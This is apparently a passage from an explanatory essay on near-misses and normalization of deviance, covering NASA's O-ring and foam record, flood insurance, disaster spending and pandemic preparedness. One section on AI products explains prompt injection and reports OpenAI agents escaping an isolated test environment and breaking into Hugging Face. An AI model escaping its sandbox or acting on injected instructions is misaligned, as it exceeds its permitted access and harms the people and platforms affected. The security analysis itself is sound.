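Atlanta had the most near-collisions, and Madsen and colleagues ask whether its figures mean that a collision is more likely there or that its staff are better at keeping aircraft close together without mishap. Memphis had the highest rate of near-collisions, almost four times Atlanta's, but it could still be the safer airport if most of them involved slow aircraft whose pilots could see each other.

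One month without a collision is too short to show how often near-collisions end in a crash. Even if 7% of them did, there would be a 5% chance of seeing 40 in a row end safely. A 7% rate would mean about three collisions a month across the four airports. Ten years without a crash, at 40 near-collisions a month, would rule out any rate above about 0.06%, assuming that conditions had not changed. It would then be fair to say that most of these events were not very close to disaster.

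### Real storms and imagined ones

Many of the experiments asked people to imagine a danger and say what they would do. Participants did not risk drowning if they chose to stay, or have to pay for a hotel or take an elderly parent along if they chose to leave. People in a real emergency have more to lose from a wrong decision and more time to think about it, but they may also be tired, frightened or short of money.

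In *Imagining Worse than Reality*, Reinhardt compared responses to hypothetical hurricanes with the effects of actual ones and found that people reacted more strongly to the hypothetical ones. If near-miss stories have the same problem, experiments that use them may overstate both how much a real escape reassures people when it suggests resilience and how much it alarms them when it suggests vulnerability.

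In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to strike Florida, and it reached the highest hurricane category before turning away. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2023), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas by telephone during the five days when the storm threatened them, and surveyed 255 of them again several months later. Average worry about flooding at home had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, a statistically significant change but a small one for a storm that could have destroyed people's homes. Concern about the consequences of flooding, the perceived probability of a flood and the expected cost of repairs did not change significantly.

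The result partly supports Dillon and Tinsley's account, since people felt slightly less worried but didn't judge a flood less likely. It doesn't support the idea that near-misses make people imagine a milder disaster, because the expected damage stayed about the same. But Dorian is a poor test of either claim. Everyone in the area experienced the same near-miss, so de Wolf and colleagues had no comparison group. They also took their first measurements while the storm was approaching, when worry was probably unusually high. The fall in worry to 2.4 may have been a return to normal, and nobody asked the same residents how worried they had been before Dorian formed.

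Other details of the survey suggest why the effect might be small outside the laboratory. A quarter of the residents did not know they lived in an area Dorian could affect, so some may not have experienced a near-miss. During the threat, 65% were worried about damage from Dorian, but only 36% were worried about floods in general. People who think of a storm as a separate event may not change their minds much about the next storm. Residents did become more willing to take risks in general, with average risk aversion falling from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale, though this too could have been a return to normal after the caution of an emergency.

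The near-miss experiments cover several hazards and kinds of people, and their results agree. However, Dillon and Tinsley worked on most of them, and on the airline study. Other researchers might choose different stories, or define a near-miss differently, and find a smaller effect. Evidence from gambling is sometimes confused with this work, but it concerns the urge to keep playing after almost winning. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a scratch-card study. Near-wins again made people want to gamble more, but they did not buy more cards. Similarly, a near-miss could change how worried an official feels without changing what the official spends on flood defences.

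### When reassurance is reasonable

Sandman argues that safety professionals and workers may both reason correctly and still disagree about a near-miss, because they start with different knowledge. A safety officer who knows that one near-miss in fifty ends in an explosion will take an increase in near-misses as a sign that an explosion is more likely. Workers who don't know the ratio will treat each harmless near-miss as evidence about it. After a tank has "almost exploded" hundreds of times, they can reasonably conclude that these events were less close to disaster than the officer says. Sandman offers this as a hypothesis and knows of no study that has tested it.

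Whether an escape is evidence of resilience also depends on whether it tested anything. If a house comes through three direct hits from hurricanes unharmed, it is probably sturdy, and the family has good reason to feel safer. But if all three storms turned away before reaching the coast, the escapes don't show whether the house could withstand a hurricane.

The family can easily confuse these two histories, because in both it has come through three hurricane warnings without damage. In the experiments, luck played a part in the escape and participants had information about the risk, so they had much less reason to feel reassured than they would after three direct hits. This is why Tinsley and colleagues can say that their participants "illegitimately underestimate the danger". It would be unfair to say the same of a real official whose dam had held through three floods, unless the engineers'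 estimate already accounted for the dam's strength in floods.

People can also read too much danger into near-misses. After a tank explodes, investigators search its history for warnings and usually find some, but they rarely check how many tanks with similar histories haven't exploded. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 tanks exploded last year, and all 10 had had a near-miss the year before. If 300 of the other tanks had also had one, then only 10 of the 310 tanks with a near-miss exploded, or about 3%. A near-miss would be a good reason to inspect a tank, since none of the 690 tanks without one exploded, but it wouldn't mean that an explosion was likely.

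## How organizations come to accept known faults: normalization of deviance

NASA had known for years about the kind of damage that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. After flights, engineers took the boosters apart, measured the burnt rubber in their joints and judged the shuttle safe to fly again. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

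In a later chapter for NASA (2006), Vaughan describes how this happened with the space shuttle. A part behaves in a way its design does not allow, which is a signal of danger. Engineers study the damage and calculate that the part could survive somewhat more. Managers approve the next launch, and the shuttle comes back safely. From then on, engineers treat that kind of damage as expected. When they find something worse, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

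Vaughan thinks the signals were much less clear at the time than they look now. A damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage came in such unusual conditions that engineers did not expect to see it again. Once damage became common, they took its regularity as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

### The O-ring record

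Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. Hot gas that got past both could burn through the casing and destroy the shuttle. According to the official investigation, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings at all.

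The first warning came in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, when a test showed that the joints between booster segments, known as field joints, opened slightly under pressure. Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that his branch chief signed. In the first, he warned of "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

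In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once a field joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup for a part this critical, so Michael Weeks at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. He recalled that people thought the booster was "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

The table shows how NASA responded to the main cases of damage.

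| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 6th, April 1983 | Signs of heat on primary rings in both nozzle joints | Did not mention it at the next flight's review |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted that some erosion might happen again |
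| 15th, January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring | Called the risk acceptable |
| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

After the tenth flight, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. Based on that 5% margin, Marshall recorded that erosion was no reason to delay future launches.

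On the seventeenth flight, gas eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. Before launch, technicians checked each joint for leaks by pumping air into it, and he believed that the putty packed into this joint had hidden the bad seal. The remedy was to double the air pressure in the test. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and the holes let in the jets of hot gas that damaged the rings. As technicians raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

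NASA loosened its standard by accepting new kinds of damage: first erosion, then soot behind the primary ring, then heat on the backup ring. Erosion in the field joints never again went as deep as on the second flight, but damage became more common. Signs of heat, erosion or leaking gas appeared on two of the first nine flights (one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect it) and on twelve of the next fifteen.

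Some engineers were alarmed. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned that if a primary ring failed in a field joint as it had in the nozzle, it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup held. He feared losing a flight and its launch pad. Thiokol set up a team to find a fix, but in October one of its managers wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the team's progress.

In December, Marshall asked for long-open problems to be closed, and Brian Russell of Thiokol formally requested closure of the O-ring problem, though he was still working on the solution. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later said this entry was a mistake.

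The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay because the joints were expected to be far colder than on any earlier flight. The joint that failed was at about 31°F. Managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged field joints and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. Among all the earlier flights, all four at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. Those four had also had the high-pressure leak check, but even among the fifteen flights that had it in a field joint, the chance would have been only about 1 in 90.

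### Feynman and the safety factor

Richard Feynman served on the commission. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes officials who were reassured by how shallow the damage was. On the January 1985 flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

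Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load, to allow for hidden flaws or a heavier load than planned. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three just because it is still standing. Nobody at NASA could explain why erosion was deep on one flight and absent on the next, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep.

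Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Unmanned rockets had failed on about 1 flight in 25, and he thought that 1 in 100 might be possible with special care. Engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at the manufacturer put the chance of the shuttle's main engines failing at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

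Twenty-four flights without a loss could not show which risk estimate was right, since there was a 79% chance of such a run even if the engineers' figure was correct. Feynman looked instead at the near failures. The shuttle kept coming back damaged, whereas one with a 1-in-100,000 risk might have made a long series of flawless flights.

Feynman found a similar loosening of standards in the rules for the main engines. NASA first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the engine it was approving. It later applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made that the limit for all such blades, which removed the factor of two. Finally, officials argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and no blade had broken. Feynman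 conceded that this last step might be justified if cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to replace the blades in time, but nobody had established how fast they grew.

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, explain why success can lead organizations to reduce their safety margins. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. Each success makes the next seem more likely, so they adjust the system a little, for example by making it cheaper or faster. These adjustments, which Starbuck and Milliken call fine-tuning, lower the chance of success and continue until there is a serious failure. A factory that holds a pipe with ten clamps and has no leaks might try nine, then eight, with each trial that produces no leak supporting the decision to remove another.

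Organizations also use fine-tuning to find out which precautions they don't need, and six clamps may be enough. The factory could find the limit safely by testing a spare pipe until it burst. NASA did test O-rings, but for a long time its tests didn't reproduce the cold.

### Foam strikes and Columbia

In February 2003, Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had treated foam much as it had treated the O-rings. The shuttle's design allowed for neither problem, but in both cases engineers decided after the first incident that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and later incidents seemed to confirm their judgment.

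NASA came to accept foam strikes even more easily than O-ring damage. It expected the fragile tiles that protect the shuttle from heat to need repair after each flight and had budgeted for replacements from the start, so managers saw foam damage to the tiles as a maintenance cost. They classified foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within the range of past experience. NASA had introduced the term after Challenger so that less familiar problems would get more attention.

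In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam broke off the bipod, the struts that attach the shuttle to its fuel tank, and damaged a booster. NASA gave the event a lower status than earlier losses of bipod foam. It set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. Nobody tested what a piece of bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

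Steven Wallace, a member of the investigation board, told reporters that NASA had "built a history" of foam strikes without catastrophe. The Washington Times (2003) reported that investigators had by then found bipod foam loss on at least seven of the 70 launches caught on video, while NASA's administrator had known of four. One of the seven was Columbia's last flight. The other six losses were harmless, but they were weak evidence of safety, because if each had a one-in-three chance of destroying a shuttle, there would still be a 9% chance that all six ended well.

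Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights. If the managers of 1986 had been right about the risk, the chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been less than one in a million. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, the chance was 31%.

Before Challenger, worried engineers wrote a series of memos, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar record of growing concern about foam. Better channels for dissent might therefore have helped in 1986, but they would have done less in the years before Columbia, when few people seem to have had objections to raise. Engineers did raise concerns after foam struck the shuttle on its final flight.

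### Rules, paperwork and deadlines

In the near-miss experiments, people who hear of a lucky escape feel safer and take more risks. An organization can also come to feel safer and take more risks even if nobody in it has learned the wrong lesson from experience, because its staff rely on earlier judgments recorded in its files. Mulloy took over the booster project in November 1982, a year after gas first damaged an O-ring in flight. He told the Rogers Commission that nobody expected erosion when he arrived. Marshall had not entered the 1981 damage in its problem-tracking system.

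Information also became more reassuring as it moved upwards. After the cold flight of January 1985, Marshall's review included an 18-page analysis, which warned that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the top-level review on 21 February, the analysis had shrunk to a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. An official who approved the launch based on that page may have made a reasonable decision. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's initial advice not to launch below 53°F. It thought they would almost certainly have waited if they had known everything.

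AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US government summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, identifies this scattering of knowledge as one of her main causes. Money and deadlines were another influence. Vaughan describes a "culture of production" at NASA, which needed regular launches to secure its funding from Congress. The agency still stopped flights for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for faults it had already labelled minor. In 2002, managers were trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this goal encouraged them to keep flying after the October foam strike.

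In her chapter for NASA, Vaughan writes that staff who had followed every rule felt they had done everything possible for safety. This makes the problem hard to solve by replacing people. A more cautious new manager will still inherit the old classifications and have to explain why a fault accepted in twenty reviews should now stop a launch.

### Whether managers knowingly took the risk

Many people drew a simpler conclusion from Challenger, that managers under pressure knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a guide to Vaughan's book, says she set out to refute this story of "amoral calculation". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

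Saying that managers knew a disaster was likely is a very different accusation from saying that they should have known. They certainly knew that gas was burning the rings and that a failed joint would kill the crew, but several testified that they still expected the backup ring to work in all but the worst cases, years after NASA had officially stopped relying on it. That expectation is hard to excuse as engineering. But the managers also discussed the erosion in formal reviews and signed their names to the decisions, which people don't usually do when they believe a disaster is likely and want to conceal it.

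Vaughan's account fits the years up to the spring of 1985 well but is less convincing for the months after that. By then a primary ring had failed completely, and Mulloy had waived his own launch constraint six times in a row, apparently without his superiors knowing it existed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the erosion analysis had been wrong for the nozzle, it should have been suspect for the field joints too. On the night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters asked for a delay and did not get one. Managers may still have thought the danger was small, but they had clear reasons to doubt that and went ahead anyway.

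Feynman compared shuttle launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort before the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, since someone who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff judged each launch separately and thought each decision was correct. Feynman's point about the evidence holds whatever the staff believed. Their beliefs do matter for the choice of remedy, because punishment may deter a manager who gambles knowingly but will do little to deter one who sees no gamble. The board added that individuals remain responsible either way.

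### Using the phrase after the fact

Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, traces how her theory spread beyond sociology into public and policy debate after the Columbia accident, and finds that analogy started this. Analogies are easy to draw after an accident because investigators can nearly always find a rule that someone had been breaking. "Normalization of deviance" then sounds like an explanation, but it may only rename the lapse.

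In Vaughan's narrow sense, normalization of deviance requires a known departure from a standard, a judgment that the departure is tolerable, and a later judgment that relies on the earlier one. The term applies if a ward finds that nurses often skip checking patients' names, decides that no patient has been harmed, and so drops the check from its training. It does not apply to a nurse who forgets the check by mistake on a busy night.

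The theory also rests heavily on the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which investigators studied because they ended in disaster. Shuttles returned from every mission with many anomalies. NASA accepted many of these, and most never destroyed anything. The two accidents therefore show how the process works, but not how often it ends in disaster.

### AI products and the missing attack

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay applying Vaughan's idea to AI. It concerns products that let a language model act on unchecked text, for example by running code or sending messages. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads them may follow them.

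Simon Willison's post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) recommends an essay and quotes its main argument, that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when someone is trying to mislead them. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies gradually relax their precautions or stop asking a human to approve each action, mistaking "the absence of a successful attack" for security. Willison, a programmer, had worried about this for some time and wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious economic harm.

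In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) says that he and many others give coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, almost complete control of their computers. Each time his computer comes to no harm, he thinks, "oh, it's fine". He predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year, at worst a malicious program that spreads from one developer to the next. He also admitted that every six months he predicts a major prompt injection attack, and that it hasn't happened yet.

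Those failed predictions count against him more if he thought an attack was likely, but he gave no probability. Either way, his claim that the products are vulnerable doesn't depend on when someone chooses to attack them.

Like NASA, developers know about the flaw and keep using the products, partly because nothing bad has happened to them. But NASA had a written design standard and measured each departure from it to a thousandth of an inch. AI companies have no equally clear standard to depart from, unless one uses the ordinary rules of computer security against giving untrusted code control of a machine. By that standard, the departure is large. In *Secure By Design roundup*, a software security newsletter, Shostack (2026) agrees with Rehberger that people are coming to accept defences for AI that would be shocking anywhere else.

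For deliberate attacks, years of safe use may be even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's safe flights were. Suppose a coding agent completes 100,000 tasks without deleting anything important. By the rule of three, accidental deletions under similar conditions probably occur in fewer than 3 tasks per 100,000, which is far better evidence than NASA ever had from its flights. But if nobody has tried to hijack the agent, the record would be the same whether hidden instructions worked once in a thousand attempts or every other time. Unlike cold weather, attackers can also look for the weakest point and change their methods once they have a reason to try. A company would learn more by planting hidden instructions itself and counting how often the agent follows them.

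AI companies may learn more from small failures than NASA did, because a developer who loses some files can restore them and tell others. Willison also predicted that in 2026 programmers would solve sandboxing, the practice of running code in an isolated space where it can do little damage. If people are strengthening some safeguards while relaxing others, safety is not simply drifting downwards. To show a drift, researchers would have to measure whether developers give agents more access or approve fewer actions by hand after months without trouble, and compare them with developers whose agents have caused harm.

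Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons from Challenger and other disasters for organizations that build AI. They warn against constant rush, cultures in which nobody wants bad news, and confidence based on how a component performs by itself. One of their examples is Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX airliner was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. NASA had made a similar argument for its booster joints, citing the good record of the Titan rocket, whose O-rings were not meant to take the full force of the gas. Likewise, an AI model's good behavior as a chatbot may be a poor guide to how it will behave with access to a company's files.

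In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison (2026), in *257 posts tagged "coding-agents"*, calls this a very sophisticated accidental cyberattack. It made headlines, but he had been predicting a different event, a prompt injection attack, in which an outsider uses hidden instructions to take over other people's agents. A company that guards only against a repeat of the July break-in could still be exposed to prompt injection.

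## How governments have acted after quiet years and after close calls

Few governments leave records as full as NASA's of how their standards slipped, so researchers have to infer how worried people are from what they insure, how they vote and what legislatures fund.

### Flood insurance

American households decide each year whether to buy flood insurance, at prices the federal government sets. A flood barely changes those prices, so cheaper cover can't explain a rise in purchases afterwards. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2014) used this to study how floods change people's sense of the danger. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a large flood, peaked the next year at 9% above its earlier level, and then fell steadily until, after nine years, the difference was no longer statistically detectable. When the same community flooded again, the pattern repeated.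 At the peak, a town that had 100 policies before the flood would have had about 109, and most uninsured households stayed uninsured.

Most of these communities had flood maps and decades of flood records, so one more flood should have taught residents little. Gallagher compared their behaviour with a general version of the rule of succession. After *S* floods in *t* years, the estimated annual hazard is

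(*S* + α) / (*t* + α + β),

where α and β express the starting belief. Setting both to 1 gives Laplace's rule. As the record lengthens, each new flood matters less, and this formula could not match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline. The best fit was always a version in which older years count for less than recent ones.

Suppose a town has flooded five times in fifty years, and its residents judge the risk only from its flood record. A resident who counts every year equally estimates the yearly chance of a flood at 10%. Her estimate rises to 12% after another flood and returns to 10% after ten quiet years. A second resident gives each year 10% less weight than the year after it, so she in effect remembers about ten years. Her estimate jumps from 10% to 19% after the flood, then falls to 11% after five quiet years and below 7% after ten.

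The fall in take-up could be due to migration rather than forgetting, because newcomers may know only about the floods since they arrived. Take-up did fall faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, and a model with ordinary rates of migration and no forgetting could also match the data. Governments could lose knowledge of past disasters in the same way, since ministers and agency heads change much faster than homeowners do.

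Local television news also seems to have led people to buy flood insurance. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community, regardless of the distance between them or whether their flood histories were similar. Some households that accept federal disaster aid must then buy insurance, which may explain part of the rise in flooded towns but not the purchases hundreds of miles away.

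These floods were too frequent to count as rare catastrophes, since the median county had three in 18 years. At that rate, there is about an 80% chance that a county has flooded in the past nine years, so some of the extra concern will usually remain when the next flood comes. For a disaster with a 1% annual chance, the chance that one happened in the past nine years is only 9%.

### Votes for relief and for preparedness

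Politicians may have good electoral reasons to spend on relief after a disaster rather than on preparedness before it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. They estimated that each extra vote required about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

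Voters were passing up a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Including savings in later cycles, and allowing for interest and for projects wearing out, each dollar saved about $15.

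The $15 figure is uncertain. The margin of error in the damage estimate allows savings of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent in the first cycle. The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, so if the government chose the best ones first, the next dollar spent will save less.

Federal spending was meanwhile shifting towards relief. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. In the three years before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding a firefighter grant programme that was mostly about terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the shift was partly a response to criticism of failures to help victims after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Those disasters did get officials' attention, but the criticism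 gave them a reason to improve relief rather than to limit the damage from future disasters.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked voters directly what they want, rather than inferring it from votes as Healy and Malhotra did. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, and a majority wanted to spend more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Favouring prevention in a survey is easy, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures to fund it passed as often as others.

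The two findings are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief comes just after a disaster, when reporters are there, while few people notice a new drainage channel. Legislators may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research in which state legislators typically thought their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. Officials who make that mistake will overestimate how much political support a precaution would lose them.

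### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) proposed vaccinating the whole country, arguing in a memo to the health secretary that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

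*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes a programme that had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. No pandemic came. Doctors reported what seemed to be an unusually high number of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme in December. In February 1977, a new health secretary dismissed the CDC's director.

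That director was David Sencer, so he was defending his own decision when he and Millar wrote that the government had been right to put protection first. They concede that starting vaccinations based on one outbreak deserves serious debate. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine instead, which would have kept most of the protection available without exposing millions of people to a side effect. But calling the decision wrong just because no pandemic came would be outcome bias.

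A false alarm can lead a government to prepare more. The United States wrote its first national pandemic plan in 1978 because the 1976 scare had shown the need for one, according to *Influenza Pandemic* (2000), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency. The government convened experts to revise the plan in 1993, but in October 2000 it still had no date for finishing. American Medical News (2004) reported that the new plan was still unpublished in early 2004.

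Officials had been warned of the danger and still delayed. In 1997, a bird flu virus in Hong Kong killed 6 of the 18 people who fell ill, and GAO noted that it might have been very difficult to control had it spread easily between people. The CDC estimated that a moderately severe pandemic could kill up to 207,000 Americans and cost $167 billion. Yet the health department gave only nine states grants to help write pandemic plans, each worth at most $13,000. Officials may have believed the estimate and still thought other work was more urgent. They also had the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme to consider. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry that the new health secretary commissioned, found that the programme had steadily damaged health authorities' credibility.

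Pandemic planning sped up when bird flu returned to Asia. The White House issued a national strategy in 2005 and an implementation plan in 2006 (GAO, *Influenza Pandemic*, 2007), and Congress paid for supplies.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

The 2009 pandemic was another swine flu, and a mild one. The US government sent out 85 million N95 masks, which filter most airborne particles, from its emergency stockpile. According to the Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, manufacturers, who stood to profit, urged the government to restock at once, but it mostly did not. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held 12 million N95 masks by ProPublica's count and 13 million by that of Fortune (2020), about a seventh of the number sent out for the 2009 pandemic.

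The budget documents suggest that this was mainly the result of politics rather than complacency after a lucky escape. The administration asked for $655 million for the stockpile in 2011, about 10% more than the year before. Congress gave the stockpile $534 million during a fight over all federal spending. The administration then asked for only $486 million, citing the "current fiscal climate", and a year later it warned that lower funding could mean fewer people getting treatment in a pandemic. The stockpile's managers also preferred to buy drugs that nobody else would buy, since masks were normally easy to find.

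Some of those who made the cuts seem to have thought a pandemic was too unpredictable to plan for. Denny Rehberg, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the stockpile, compared predicting one to foreseeing the September 11 attacks. But he told ProPublica this after COVID-19 had arrived, when he had a reason to defend the cuts.

The evidence that beliefs changed is stronger in Britain. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the 2009 pandemic did less harm than a typical flu season. The inquiry found that the episode lulled the government "into a false sense of security", according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. A government review a year before COVID-19 praised Britain's "world-leading capabilities", according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, although repeated exercises had exposed shortages of protective equipment, testing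 and hospital capacity.

British officials still believed a pandemic could happen, and they focused their planning on influenza, which the inquiry agrees was the biggest predictable pandemic threat. But they overestimated how ready they were, as one would expect if they had seen the 2009 pandemic as a test the country had passed. That pandemic was mild, so it could show little about how the country would handle a severe one. Preparing for influenza also left the country badly exposed to a coronavirus.

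By contrast, South Korea changed its law after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a more lethal coronavirus, which infected 186 people there and killed 38, about a fifth of them. The change let laboratories use new tests quickly in an emergency, and they did so in early 2020. The MERS outbreak was small, but its death rate and the failures it exposed inside well-known hospitals made it much harder to see as a success.

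### Preparedness money before and after COVID-19

The main federal grants that help American states prepare for health emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002 to $651 million in 2016, according to Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. Funding for a parallel hospital programme fell from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million. The starting figures were high because the attacks of 2001 had just raised both budgets, but the decline continued through an Ebola epidemic and the arrival of Zika.

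COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but federal grants that help states prepare for health emergencies have not kept up with inflation. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), a briefing from a group that lobbies for public health funding, lists the grants at $735 million in both 2025 and 2026. After inflation, that is about a sixth less than in 2016 and less than half of the 2002 figure. Emergency money made up the difference for a while, but it is running out. In May 2025 the White House proposed abolishing the separate programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies, according to Infection Control Today's *The Chopping Block* (2025).

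Uneventful experience cannot have held these budgets down, because the years before them were far from quiet. If preparedness funding shrinks after the worst pandemic in a century, a fall during quiet years is weak evidence that the quiet caused it. Budgets are also a crude measure of readiness. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026) describes an audit which found that the two programmes don't adequately track whether states could respond to an emergency.

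### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Governments have sometimes acted quickly after close calls. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By June 1963 they had agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. According to an essay in the newsletter The Option Space, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on nuclear arsenals in 1972 built on these narrow agreements.

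The leaders' beliefs seem to have changed along with their incentives. President Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war had been between one in three and even. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had lived through the danger themselves and had the power to act on it, a combination that is rare in close calls.

They also had existing proposals to work from. Messages between them had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, but people had suggested a direct line before it. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, when radioactive fallout was already a public worry, so there might have been a treaty without the crisis. Both sides still kept testing underground, and their arsenals kept growing. The last treaty limiting those arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) points out that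 this left the two countries without a binding arms control agreement for the first time in over fifty years. The passing of the generation that remembered 1962 may have made it easier to let the treaty lapse, but the war in Ukraine had already badly damaged relations.

### Three Mile Island and the accident before it

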